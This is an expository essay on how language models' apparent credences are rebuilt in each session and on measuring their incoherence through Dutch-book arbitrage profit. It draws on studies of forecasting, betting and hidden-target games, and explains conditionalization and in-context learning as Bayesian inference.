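# Belief updating and exploitability in stateless and memory-augmented language models

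## How a language model's apparent beliefs are rebuilt at each step

A language model is a computer program that continues a text one word or word fragment at a time. Companies use these programs as assistants, forecasters and purchasing agents, and much of the output in these jobs amounts to a judgement about something uncertain, such as whether a patient has diabetes or a shipment will arrive on time. Belief updating is how these judgements change as evidence comes in. A system is exploitable if its judgements, or the way they change, let someone else make a sure profit at the expense of the system or its principal, the person or firm it acts for.

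Philosophers, statisticians and economists developed the theory of belief updating and exploitability for agents that persist over time. A person who thinks on Monday that rain is unlikely still has that opinion on Tuesday, or at least some trace of it. A language model lacks this continuity. It recomputes its apparent beliefs at each step, and the result depends on its fixed weights, the text in front of it, anything a memory system has retrieved, and chance.

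A small manufacturer needs steel brackets by Friday. On Monday a buyer asks an AI assistant how likely the supplier is to deliver by then, and the assistant answers 60%. On Tuesday a colleague opens a new conversation, asks how likely the supplier is to miss the deadline, and gets 50%. On Wednesday a dispatch notice arrives and somebody asks again. The assistant had no stored opinion, so it did not change its mind between Monday and Tuesday.

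### From weights to the next word

The weights of a model are numbers, usually billions of them, which training sets and ordinary use leaves alone. The context is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output: the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any documents someone has added. The program splits the context into tokens (words or fragments of words), runs them through a long series of calculations with the weights, and ends with a score *s* for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

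P(token *i*) = exp(*s_i* / *T*) / Σ_j exp(*s_j* / *T*)

A sampling routine draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the context, and the program then repeats the whole calculation for the next token. The operator sets the temperature, *T*. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and at temperature 0 the routine takes that token.

Sampling temperature can have a large effect on a model's answers. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, then asked whether the number was 7. With the same weights and text, the model answered yes in 60.5% of 200 fresh trials at temperature 1, and in 89.5% at temperature 0.1.

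In the standard design, the only random step is drawing the next token. Serving software stores intermediate results to avoid repeating work, but the weights and the text so far fully determine those results. A random choice can therefore affect the next step only if it ends up in the text. When a session (one conversation or task run) ends, the software drops its context. The next session uses the same weights but starts with only the standing instructions and a new question.

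### Three ways to set up the assistant

A stateless model carries nothing from one session to the next except its weights. If its answers on Monday and Tuesday agree, it is because the same weights processed similar text. A change in wording or a different random sample is enough to explain a disagreement.

The manufacturer could instead keep the whole week in a single long context. On Wednesday the model's context would then include Monday's question, its own reply of 60% and the dispatch notice. This looks much more like a person with a memory, though the model still processes Monday's answer as text, like everything else in the context. The reasoning behind that answer may also be missing. Many current models write out hidden reasoning before they reply, and Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, point out that standard chat interfaces discard this reasoning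 between turns.

A memory-augmented model has a store outside the context. After each session, in the write step, a model run condenses the conversation into notes. Before the next session, in the retrieval step, a search routine looks for the notes closest in meaning to the new question and pastes them into the context. Commercial and research systems differ in the details. Baldelli and colleagues tested four systems, including Mem0 and A-Mem. Mem0 extracts facts from the recent conversation and adds, updates or deletes entries accordingly, while A-Mem writes linked notes with keywords and tags. In their set-up, Mem0 fetched ten entries at a time and A-Mem fetched eight. The systems fetched entries at every turn in those tests, but the same two steps also connect sessions. On Wednesday the assistant might start with a line such as "supplier probably on time, 60%", with no record of the reasons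 behind it, and that line can be stale or wrong.

A thread is a series of model runs in which each run receives context or notes from an earlier one. Long contexts and memory stores both produce threads, while a stateless assistant's threads last only for a single session.

### The hidden-target game

If nothing persists outside the text, a model should be unable to make a random choice silently and stick to it. Several groups have tested this by asking models to choose something without revealing it.

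Huang and colleagues used the simplest version. They asked 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, inserted "Got it!" as the model's reply, and then asked whether the number was, for example, 3. They ran 200 fresh trials for each of the ten numbers. If a model settles on a number before the question and answers honestly, its chance of saying yes to 3 equals its chance of having settled on 3, so the ten yes rates must add up to 1. For seven of the models they added up to 0, because the answer was no every time. A few models came close to 1, including the GPT-4o version above with 1.085, but that was luck, since the same model's sum was 2.18 with three numbers to choose from and 0.08 with twenty.

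The test can provide evidence that a model has no number in mind, but it can't confirm that the model has one. A model that answered yes at random one time in ten would score a perfect 1 without having chosen a number. Even a sum of 0 is consistent with a model that has a number and always denies it, though nobody seems to think that likely.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tracked a model's supposed secret through a whole conversation. They gave one model, the proposer, ten numbers or ten named things, labelled 0 to 9, and told it to pick one silently as its target. A second model tried to identify the target by asking yes/no questions. After every turn, the experimenters copied the conversation into a side branch and asked the proposer there for its target's label, to keep the probe out of the main game. Where the provider allowed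 it, they also recorded the probabilities the proposer gave to the ten labels. They set the temperature to 0 for the models in the table below, so ordinary sampling noise should not explain a change of target. The drift rate is the number of target changes divided by the number of turns.

| Proposer | Drift rate, numbers | Drift rate, named things | Games with a contradiction, numbers | Games with a contradiction, named things |
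|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% | 43% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 38% | 38% | 81% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% | 0% | 3% |

The target changed at least once in nearly every game. For the last two columns, Luo and colleagues used another model to judge whether the proposer's spoken answers contradicted each other. GPT-4o's target moved in over two fifths of turns in the number game, but the judge found no contradiction in any game, so a user would have noticed nothing. Claude's figure is 100% with no variation between games, which is odd enough that the probe itself may have contributed to it. The labels from 0 to 9 are artificial in any case, and the models are now old.

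The argument for why this happens does not depend on the model's age, however, and Baldelli and colleagues give it as a short proof for the word game Hangman. Suppose that both CRANE and CRATE fit the transcript so far, and the player guesses N. The right reply is "yes" if the secret is CRANE and "no" if it is CRATE. The model's reply depends only on the transcript, which is the same in both cases, so a single probability distribution would have to make both "yes" and "no" certain, which is impossible. The proof assumes that either word could have been the secret behind the same transcript. It would not apply to a model whose weights led to CRANE in every such game, because the weights would then contain the secret.

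Their experiment bears the proof out for four open models of the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families. After four turns the experimenters forked the game, asked in one branch for the secret word, and asked in other branches about five candidates that all fitted the clues, including the word from the first branch. A run passed if the model said yes to its own word and no to the rest. Without any memory the models passed in 2% to 12% of 50 runs each. The four memory systems did no better, at 0% to 14%, since they file away what the public conversation contains and the secret was never in it. When the software made the model rewrite a private notepad at every turn and returned the notepad with the next prompt, the pass rate rose to between 76% and 100%. (On a second task, where the model plays a patient with a hidden illness, one of the four models stayed at 18% even with the notepad.)

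Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer up to 250 questions comparing a secret object with other objects by weight, length and other properties. It avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of trials. When the context included the object and the correct rankings, this rose only to 27.5%, so most of the contradictions must have a source other than a missing secret.

For beliefs, the exception in the proof is the important part. A model names the same capital for France in every session because its weights produce that answer for almost any wording of the question. The Friday delivery is more like the secret number, because the weights contain nothing about this supplier, several answers fit the text, and the answer sampled on Monday is lost by Tuesday unless somebody wrote it down.

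### What counts as a belief

A language model has no stored opinion to inspect, so "belief" must be defined in terms of its output. An apparent belief is what the model seems to hold true in a given context, and researchers measure it in one of three ways.

The stated probability is the number the model writes when asked how likely something is. The output probability comes from the model's next-token distribution. To measure it, the experimenter asks for a one-letter answer, T or F, and compares the probabilities of the two letters. If the provider hides these probabilities, the experimenter can estimate them by asking many times and counting the answers. The remaining measure is the model's choice, from which an observer infers the belief that would explain it.

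These measures can disagree, which is unsurprising because a request for a percentage, a request for one letter and an offer of a bet are different contexts and so set off different calculations. Some measures also give more information than others. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a small pilot in which models staked fictional coins on their answers, points out that a bare "yes" looks the same whether the belief behind it is 0.55 or 0.95. The size of the stake was more informative, since answers backed by 40,000 coins or more were correct about 99% of the time, and those with tiny stakes much less often. But asking about bets does not always reveal how confident a model is. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4o gave 1:1 in 81% of cases when asked for fair odds on its own answers. Those odds imply a 50% chance of being correct, but about two thirds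 of its answers were correct.

Comparing stated numbers with choices requires a common scale, traditionally price. Suppose a ticket pays 1 euro if the supplier delivers by Friday and nothing otherwise. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and for someone with a credence of 0.6 in delivery, the ticket's fair price is 60 cents, at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell it. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) describes credences in terms of odds, where someone with a credence of 0.6 can accept a bet that wins 4 euros or loses 6, since 0.6 × 4 equals 0.4 × 6. The scale assumes that the second euro is worth as much as the first, which is reasonable for small sums. Instructions to trade at a profit for its principal are enough for the scale to apply to a model, whether or not the model enjoys money.

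The same credence should then determine many decisions that look different. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) builds its test questions by turning a single threshold, such as 25%, into different bets: an insurance premium of 100 for a payout of 400, a stake of 100 that could win 300, and a contract at a price of 100 with a possible profit of 300. Each breaks even at 25%, so a model with a credence of 30% should accept them all.

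### Whether the stated number explains the decision

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) report the most discouraging test of this kind in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*. They obtained both stated and output probabilities from seven models for open questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, then had the models bet on the same questions at the market's odds. A model that gives an event a 70% chance when the market's odds imply 50% should bet on the event. Each model bet on the side its own probability favoured at most 79% of the time, however belief was measured and whatever goal the bettor was given. In many of these setups, the GPT models bet on the wrong side more than half the time. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so not knowing how to bet doesn't fully explain the errors.

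A weakness in the design, though, is that the betting prompt gave the market's probability and described the market as fair, while the prompt that asked for the belief did neither. A market price is evidence, so a model that used it would have had a different apparent belief when betting, and a bet that looks wrong given the earlier probability might be right given the later one. Pal and colleagues did tell the models to bet in line with their beliefs, but this helps only if the model has an earlier belief to return to.

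Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, avoid this by giving the model identical evidence in two separate contexts, asking for a probability in one and a decision in the other. Each of their four medical tasks had 200 cases and five repetitions, and the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Their two checks assume nothing about how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm.

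One test is sufficiency, which requires that once an observer knows the model's stated probability, the model's decision adds no information about the outcome. Suppose a model states 30% for each of two patients, then diagnoses the disease in one and rules it out in the other, and such decisions tend to match who is really ill. Some information about the patients must then have affected the decision without affecting the stated probability. All 16 pairs of task and model failed this test, but the size of the failure matters more than the count. Adding the decision to the stated probability cut the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, the weakest model, and by 5% or 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and the two settings of GPT-5. In two of those last three cases, the error margin includes zero.

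Their other check is monotonicity, meaning that as the stated probability rises, choices should shift towards the actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. This held clearly in nine of the 16 pairs, held weakly in six, and failed in one. A model that passes both checks behaves like a roughly rational decision maker who believes the stated number. Yamin and colleagues add that a sufficiently skilled deceiver would pass too.

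Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask whether any single number, stated or not, would account for everything a model does in a case. They gave nine language models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in each of three domains: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf (where players try to identify the secret wolf), and the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, in various forms, and the rest asked for decisions. A statistical model then used some of the answers to infer one hidden value between 0 and 1 for each case, and used that value to predict the other answers. For the most capable language models, it ranked a pair of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For the best models, the plain stated probability alone provided over 90% of that predictive power.

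Thirteen of the prompts required a decision, and twelve of these came in matched sets that expressed the same cut-off in three ways: act if the probability exceeds 33%, act given that a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, or take a bet that wins two points or loses one. Weaker models' cut-offs varied with the wording and were often higher when the prompt described a bet. These differences mostly disappeared in the strongest model. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. The gap between a model's stated belief and the threshold at which its yes/no decisions flip is smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 than for Llama 4 and Qwen 3.6.

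So the discouraging result of 2025 probably does not carry over to the best models of 2026. The later experiments used both better models and better tests, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from each. But strong models did better than weak ones within the later experiments, which suggests that capability accounts for a good part of it.

A model's apparent belief can still vary with the reasoning it happens to generate. Smolin and Wilder also sampled five passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. In the two models they tried, about half the variation in the answers to a case came from which passage the model had generated. Two buyers who type the same words may get 55% and 70%, and much of the gap may come from reasoning that neither of them sees. It is therefore an open question whether the belief belongs to the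 session, the thread or the model.

### What a set of credences should satisfy

Nobody can make a sure profit from a single credence of 0.6, however well or badly informed it is, but two credences can make a sure profit possible. On Monday the assistant gave delivery by Friday a credence of 0.6, and on Tuesday it gave failure to deliver by Friday a credence of 0.5. Exactly one of the two will happen. If the assistant trades for the manufacturer at these prices, a counterparty can sell it a ticket on delivery for 60 cents and a ticket on failure for 50 cents. The manufacturer pays 1.10 euros and receives 1 euro on Friday, whichever ticket wins. If the two credences had added up to 0.9, the counterparty would have bought both tickets from the assistant and also made 10 cents.

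This is the simplest example of a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the bettor's own credences but together lose money whatever happens. Credences are coherent when they agree with some single probability distribution. If exactly one of two outcomes must occur, this means the two credences add up to 1. Coherent credences can still be inaccurate, since credences of 0.99 and 0.01 are safe from this trade even if the supplier went bankrupt last week.

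Coherence in this sense applies to a single set of credences. Updating on evidence also requires a rule that connects an earlier set with a later one. Under the standard rule, conditionalization, the new credence in a claim equals the old credence in it given the evidence learned. Suppose that on Monday, alongside the 0.6 credence in delivery by Friday, the credence in a dispatch notice by Wednesday is 0.8 if the supplier is going to be on time and 0.3 if it is going to be late. The credence in on-time delivery with a notice is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the credence in late delivery with a notice is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the total credence in a notice is 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60. When the notice arrives, the new credence in delivery by Friday should be 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.8.

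A person who conditionalizes starts from the old credence and revises it. The assistant on Wednesday produces its number from its weights and the Wednesday context, so Monday's 0.6 affects the answer only if that context includes it as text. The long-context assistant's context includes it, the memory-augmented assistant's does if the write step recorded it and the retrieval step found it, and the stateless assistant's does not. Any of them might still arrive at 0.8 if training has set the weights so that the answers with and without the notice are related as conditionalization requires.

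## Coherence among answers given in separate sessions

Adding the assistant's 0.6 for delivery on Monday to its 0.5 for failure on Tuesday is enough to show that the two answers are inconsistent, but a firm that asks a model hundreds of related questions in separate sessions needs a more general test. It also needs a way to tell whether one set of answers is less coherent than another.

### Guaranteed profit as a yardstick

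The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published the general test in 1937. He proved that the probabilities someone assigns to any finite list of events with known logical relations are coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. Coherent probabilities agree with some distribution, so any set of bets priced at those probabilities breaks even on average under that distribution, which is impossible for bets that win in every outcome. The converse is more useful in practice, because it means that any incoherent set of probabilities, however large, allows a sure profit.

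Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the size of that profit to measure incoherence. Suppose a model assigns the probabilities *p_1* to *p_n* to *n* events. Write *M_ij* = 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j*, and 0 if it doesn't. A trader stakes *b_i* on event *i* by buying *b_i* one-euro tickets at the price *p_i*. A negative *b_i* means selling tickets. The arbitrage profit is the most the trader can guarantee with total stakes of at most one:

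max over *b* of min over *j* of Σ_i *b_i* (*M_ij* − *p_i*), where Σ_i |*b_i*| ≤ 1

Without the limit on stakes, the trader could double the profit by doubling every bet.

Their worked example concerns a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in units of its usual daily variation. A model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. The trader buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range, sells a third of a ticket on the wide one, and gains (0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833) / 3 = 0.0111 euros. The trader keeps this 1.1 cents wherever the return lands. If it lands in the wide range, the winnings from one narrow ticket cover the payout on the wide one, and if it lands outside, all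 three tickets are worthless.

The prompt listed the stock's last 60 daily returns, and the three probabilities equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. The model may just have counted past returns and miscounted by two.

Arbitrage profit also equals the distance *d* from the model's probabilities to the nearest coherent set, measured as the largest difference on any one event. In the example, raising the two narrow probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by 0.0111 makes them coherent. The profit can't exceed *d*, because if the nearest coherent probabilities were the true ones, each euro staked would earn at most *d* on average, and a guaranteed profit can't exceed the average profit. The minimax theorem, a standard result from game theory, shows that the trader can reach *d*. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) uses the same measure and traces the equality to work published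 between 2002 and 2015. For the assistant's answers about the brackets, the nearest coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.45, so the arbitrage profit is 0.05 per euro staked.

The score depends on which events the tester asks about, and adding events can raise it but never lower it. The score does not measure accuracy.

### Earlier checks on forecasts

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, had already used guaranteed profit to score models on ten logical rules, one rule at a time. Some rules were simple, such as that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1. Others involved conditional probabilities, such as that the probability of A times the probability of B given A must equal the probability of both. The researchers asked the model each question separately.

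Their imaginary trader deals with a market maker whose prices move with the logarithm of the probability, which makes errors near 0 and 1 more expensive. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its negation miss the correct total of 1 by 0.1, and so do 0.89 and 0.01. Andrews and Sarkar's measure gives both pairs a score of 0.05. The logarithmic formula gives the first pair about 0.01 and the second about 0.057. The higher score for the second pair seems right, because the forecaster gives the same event an 11% chance in one answer and a 1% chance in the other.

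Paleka and colleagues counted a violation only if it was at least as bad as answering one question with 0.5 and the other with 0.6, since no forecaster gives the same number every time. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, still broke the negation rule in 58% of the pairs based on questions from forecasting sites and 52% of those based on news articles. It did about as badly when the two questions were paraphrases.

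They hoped to use coherence as an early sign of accuracy for questions that will not resolve for years. Averaged over all ten rules, models with more violations tended to make worse forecasts, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.85 depending on the questions and the scoring method. Violations of the conditional probability rule predicted forecasting error best, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.92. The negation rule, which a model can satisfy perfectly by answering 50% to everything, was unreliable. For the news questions, violations of it had a slightly negative correlation with forecasting error.

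### Fourteen questions about one stock

Andrews and Sarkar test a whole set of events at once because checking rules one at a time can miss contradictions that only appear across many answers. They picked two stocks for each of 50 trading dates between August and December 2025, for a total of 100 stock-days. For each one, they gave the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns without the company's name. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, with borders at −1, 0 and 1, and asked about every combination of ranges except none and all four, which gives 14 events. Each question went to an independent session, as questions from different users would.

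Most of the experiments used the open model GPT-OSS-120B, partly because it had seemed especially coherent in early trials. Its average arbitrage profit was 0.0021 per unit staked, or about 21 cents per 100 euros. This profit is small, but rounding to four decimals could account for at most 0.00005 of it. The profit was at least 0.1% on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 1% on six.

The other 14 models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and none did better. At the other extreme, Mistral Small 3.2 had an average profit of 0.1994, almost 20 euros per 100 staked. Accuracy varied much less. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), ranged from 0.197 for the best model to 0.216 for the worst. This narrow range is unsurprising because next-day stock returns are hard for anyone to predict.

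The two rankings mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. That fits the aggregate result from 2024, but it comes from 15 models and one kind of question, and several of the models may have learned about the autumn's stock prices in training. The correlation also doesn't show that making a given model more coherent would make it more accurate, since better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate.

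GPT-OSS-120B's answers were less coherent when the questions linked two stocks or two days. Adding the 16 joint events for a pair of stocks, such as both falling sharply, raised the average profit by 0.0024. Part of the increase could come from having more events to bet on, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size. In one kind of set, the joint events included all the parts of a single event, whose probabilities therefore had to add up to a known total. In the other, the joint events were parts of different events. Profit was higher for the first kind, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days, so the number of logical ties matters as well as the number of questions.

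Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. The experimenters added the same short note from the person asking to all 14 questions. Most of the seven notes they tried made the answers less coherent, including notes saying that the person had had coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. The worst were one expressing optimism about the stock and one saying that the person's gut feeling was a probability of around 70%. Such remarks could increase incoherence about tenfold, likely because the 70% pulls every answer towards it, and an event and its opposite can't both have a probability near 70%.

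Relevant information didn't reliably help either. Giving the model a table of how often past returns had fallen in each range lowered the profit, which fits the idea that the model had been miscounting. Telling it to count the returns itself and then apply judgement raised the profit considerably, as did showing it a real news headline about the company.

### Separate conversations compared with one conversation

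Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) began their study of updating, *From Prompts to Posteriors*, by testing the effect of the session itself. They asked three models for probabilities of political, economic and other events, either in a new conversation for each question or with all the related questions in one conversation. Ten scenarios tested each of three rules: the probabilities of an event and its complement must add up to 1 (normalization), a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it (monotonicity), and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability (extensionality).

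These are some of the answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in separate conversations, with the arbitrage profit for each pair worked out from the formula above:

| Rule | First question | Answer | Second question | Answer | Profit per euro staked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election? | 50% | Will someone who is not a Democrat win it? | 55% | 2.5 cents |
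| Monotonicity | Will Nvidia's stock close below $150 on any day in 2026? | 80% | Will it close below $140? | 90% | 5 cents |
| Extensionality | Will direct conflict between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10% | 3.5 cents |

The violation rate was above 50% for almost every combination of model and rule when the answers came from separate conversations. In a single conversation, it fell for all three models and all three rules, to three scenarios out of 30 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one out of 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues describe only these two reasoning models as generally coherent in a single conversation, and not Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model that doesn't reason before it answers.

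The violation rates for separate conversations probably overstate the problem. Any difference, however small, counted as a violation, and the experimenters sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so chance alone would produce some violations. Each monotonicity scenario had six thresholds and failed if even one pair was out of order. At least one pair of "equivalent" questions also isn't equivalent. One question is whether courts will "block" restrictions on postal ballots, and the other is whether they will "strike down" the restrictions, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Qwen's answers of 70% and 60% are coherent if they reflect this difference.

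The drop within a single conversation is too large for these problems to explain, since most of them affect both settings. The models evidently can apply the rules, and do so when their earlier answers are in the context. The first answer is still arbitrary, though. A model that begins with 3% for the war deaths can repeat 3% when it recognises the question, and in another conversation it can begin with 10% and repeat that. Each conversation is coherent on its own, but a trader with access to both can still profit from the difference.

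### Chance or wording

Asking a question repeatedly, word for word, separates disagreement due to chance from disagreement due to wording, because only chance can then make the answers vary.

Andrews and Sarkar ran every prompt for GPT-OSS-120B five times and averaged the five answers to each question before computing the profit. Because an average of coherent sets of probabilities is itself coherent, the averaged answers can be no further from coherence than the individual runs are on average. Averaging helped only modestly. In 95% of cases the model gave the same answer all five times, which left little chance variation to average out.

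Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, found the same pattern in a different kind of system. Jev, a commercial model from the company TypeSafe, returns a probability for a yes/no question instead of writing text. Li and colleagues gave it 160 short texts, each with exactly one of three labels, and asked in separate requests whether a given label applied and whether it did not. The sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. Jev also returns slightly different numbers for identical requests, but they estimated that this variation would produce a difference of only 0.013 in an otherwise coherent system. Averaging two repeats reduced the difference from 0.064 to 0.063.

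Most of the remaining error was in one direction. Since exactly one of the three labels applies to each text, the probabilities of the three should average one third. Jev's averaged 0.380, so its three answers added up to about 1.14. On average, it gave too high a probability to statements that named a single label, and repeating the questions would not remove this bias.

Some of the apparent incoherence also comes from how the experimenter measures the model's belief. For the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the summed probabilities of an event and its negation differed from 1 by 0.293 when Li and colleagues used the output probabilities, and by 0.122 when they used the numbers the model wrote. The output probabilities favoured "no" for both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, while the written numbers leaned towards "yes" for both. The study also used only one wording for each type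 of question, and the probabilities of "not X" and "either Y or Z" differed by 0.060 on average, although both describe the same event. Jev may therefore have trouble with rewording in general rather than with negation.

Dragonevskiy offers an explanation for why wording should matter so much. In the example, half the authors in the training text assert a claim and half deny it. Those who assert it write in a formal style 60% of the time, and those who deny it do so 40% of the time. A model that learns to predict this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.6 in a formal context and 0.4 in an informal one, because those are the shares of formal and informal text written by authors who assert it. A trader can then buy a ticket on the claim for 40 cents in the informal context and sell it for 60 cents in the formal one. More data or a larger model would not help, since ordinary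 training scores each prediction in its own context without comparing the two. The argument is about pure text prediction, and the later training that turns a model into an assistant could reduce or increase the effect.

Dragonevskiy's measurements fit this account, though they cover only small models. For four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the median arbitrage profit was at most 0.024 when all the questions had the same format. When the same claim appeared as a yes/no question in Russian and a true/false question in English, the average profit was 0.15 for the smallest model and 0.064 for the largest.

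### Joint questions and other repairs

Answers from separate sessions may be incoherent because each session sees only one question, in which case asking related questions together should help. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 events in one prompt, the arbitrage profit available against GPT-OSS-120B fell to about the level that rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also helped. Pairing more loosely connected events made the answers less coherent, so the benefit doesn't come just from having more questions in the prompt.

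Joint questioning did not help Jev, whose average miss stayed at 0.064 when Li and colleagues sent all ten of their questions about a text in a single request. Jev's answer to one question may never become input for the next, but its design isn't public. Joint questioning also requires someone to know all the questions in advance. The buyer could have asked about delivery and failure together on Monday, but could not have included a question that a colleague will think of next week.

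Another approach is to collect the separate answers and adjust them afterwards. Moving the assistant's 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the total squared error from 0.41 to 0.405 if the brackets arrive, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if they don't. Moving any incoherent set of answers to the nearest coherent set, as measured by squared differences, also lowers the error whatever the outcome. But the gain is tiny when the incoherence is small, and a lower error doesn't guarantee more correct yes/no verdicts. When Dragonevskiy adjusted a small model's answers in a similar way, the share of correct verdicts rose from 53% to 61% for pairs of a claim and its negation, but fell from 50% to 47% for pairs that worded one claim in two ways.

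Paleka and colleagues built this kind of adjustment into a forecaster. Before answering, it asked a base model one or more related questions, then adjusted the answers to agree. This made it more coherent on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve its coherence on other rules or its forecasts. Its answers could still violate even the rules it used. Suppose the base model gives a question 0.5, a paraphrase 0.6, and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 0.7. The forecaster averages each answer with the answer to the next paraphrase, so it gives the question about 0.55 and the first paraphrase about 0.65, which are as far apart as before.

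Training a model only for coherence can stop its credences from tracking the truth. Dragonevskiy trained a small model with a penalty equal to the profit a trader could make from its answers. Incoherence nearly vanished on pairs of a claim and its negation, but two of the four runs failed. One failed model gave every claim a credence of 0.5, and the other gave extreme credences that agreed with each other but not with the facts. Adding a penalty for wrong answers to questions with known answers mostly fixed this. In ten further runs, the trader's average profit across formats was 0.041, compared with 0.116 for models trained without the profit penalty, and accuracy was 85%, compared with 83%.

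### Whether separate answers ought to agree

All of this assumes that answers from separate sessions should be consistent with one another, and one could object that they needn't be. Two human forecasters who have never met have no duty to agree, even though a trader who could bet with both at their own prices would profit from the difference. Filbry and colleagues attribute the incoherence across conversations to the lack of a lasting common representation rather than to a failure to understand probability. On this view, the tests show disagreement among many forecasters, each of whom could be rational.

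But human forecasters usually disagree because they have different information or backgrounds. Two sessions of the same model share the same weights, and in these experiments they also had the same facts about the event. Apart from chance, only the wording differed, so the objection depends on whether wording can count as evidence.

The wording of a question can sometimes be evidence about its answer. A colleague who asks how likely the supplier is to *miss* the deadline may have heard something worrying, and a sensible assistant could take that into account. Dragonevskiy considers a version of this objection and accepts that style is evidence about the author in the training text, but replies that a person using the model is free to choose the language and format, and that this choice has no bearing on whether the claim is true. This reply is convincing for Russian and English versions of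 a question, but less so for a question that hints at what the asker knows. The experiment with irrelevant remarks avoids this problem because all 14 sessions had the same note. Even if someone's optimism is evidence about a stock, it should have moved all the answers to a new coherent set.

A firm that trades on the answers also has a practical reason to want agreement, since it loses money on contradictions whether they come from one forecaster or fourteen. How much it would lose is uncertain, because nobody placed these bets. Andrews and Sarkar computed the profits from stated probabilities and present them as a measure of incoherence, not as financial returns. To make those profits, a real trader would need the firm to offer every ticket at exactly the price implied by the model's probability. If the firm sold each ticket for one cent more than that and bought it for one cent less, the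 average profit against GPT-OSS-120B would disappear, while the trader would still make about 19 cents per euro staked against Mistral Small 3.2.

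## Updating on evidence within a context

Separate sessions can disagree because none of them has the others' answers in its context. Disagreement within a single context can't be explained this way. By Wednesday the assistant may have the supplier's delivery record, a storm warning and a dispatch notice in its context, and conditionalization determines what its credence in delivery by Friday should then be. The order of the documents should not affect that credence.

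### Learning from context as Bayesian inference

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its context without any change to its weights. Given ten film reviews labelled "good" or "bad", it will usually label an eleventh correctly. Researchers call this in-context learning, and since 2021 several groups have argued that it is approximately Bayesian inference. On this hypothesis, the model behaves as if it had a prior over some hidden variable θ, such as the task behind the examples, updated that prior on the examples, and averaged its predictions over the values of θ that remained plausible:

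P(next item | data) = Σ_θ P(next item | θ) P(θ | data)

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, derived two properties that a Bayesian learner must have. Coin tosses can illustrate both. Suppose every bias of the coin, from never landing heads to always landing heads, is equally likely at the start. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, a Bayesian's credence in heads on the next toss is (*h* + 1) / (*n* + 2). It starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 if the first toss lands heads, then to 3/4 if the second does too.

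A sequence is exchangeable if reordering its items doesn't change its probability. The Bayesian gives heads, heads, tails a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and gives heads, tails, heads a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. De Finetti proved that, under mild conditions, a predictor treats a sequence as exchangeable if and only if its predictions come from updating some prior over a hidden variable like the coin's bias. So if the order of coin tosses affects a model's predictions, the model is not doing Bayesian inference of this kind.

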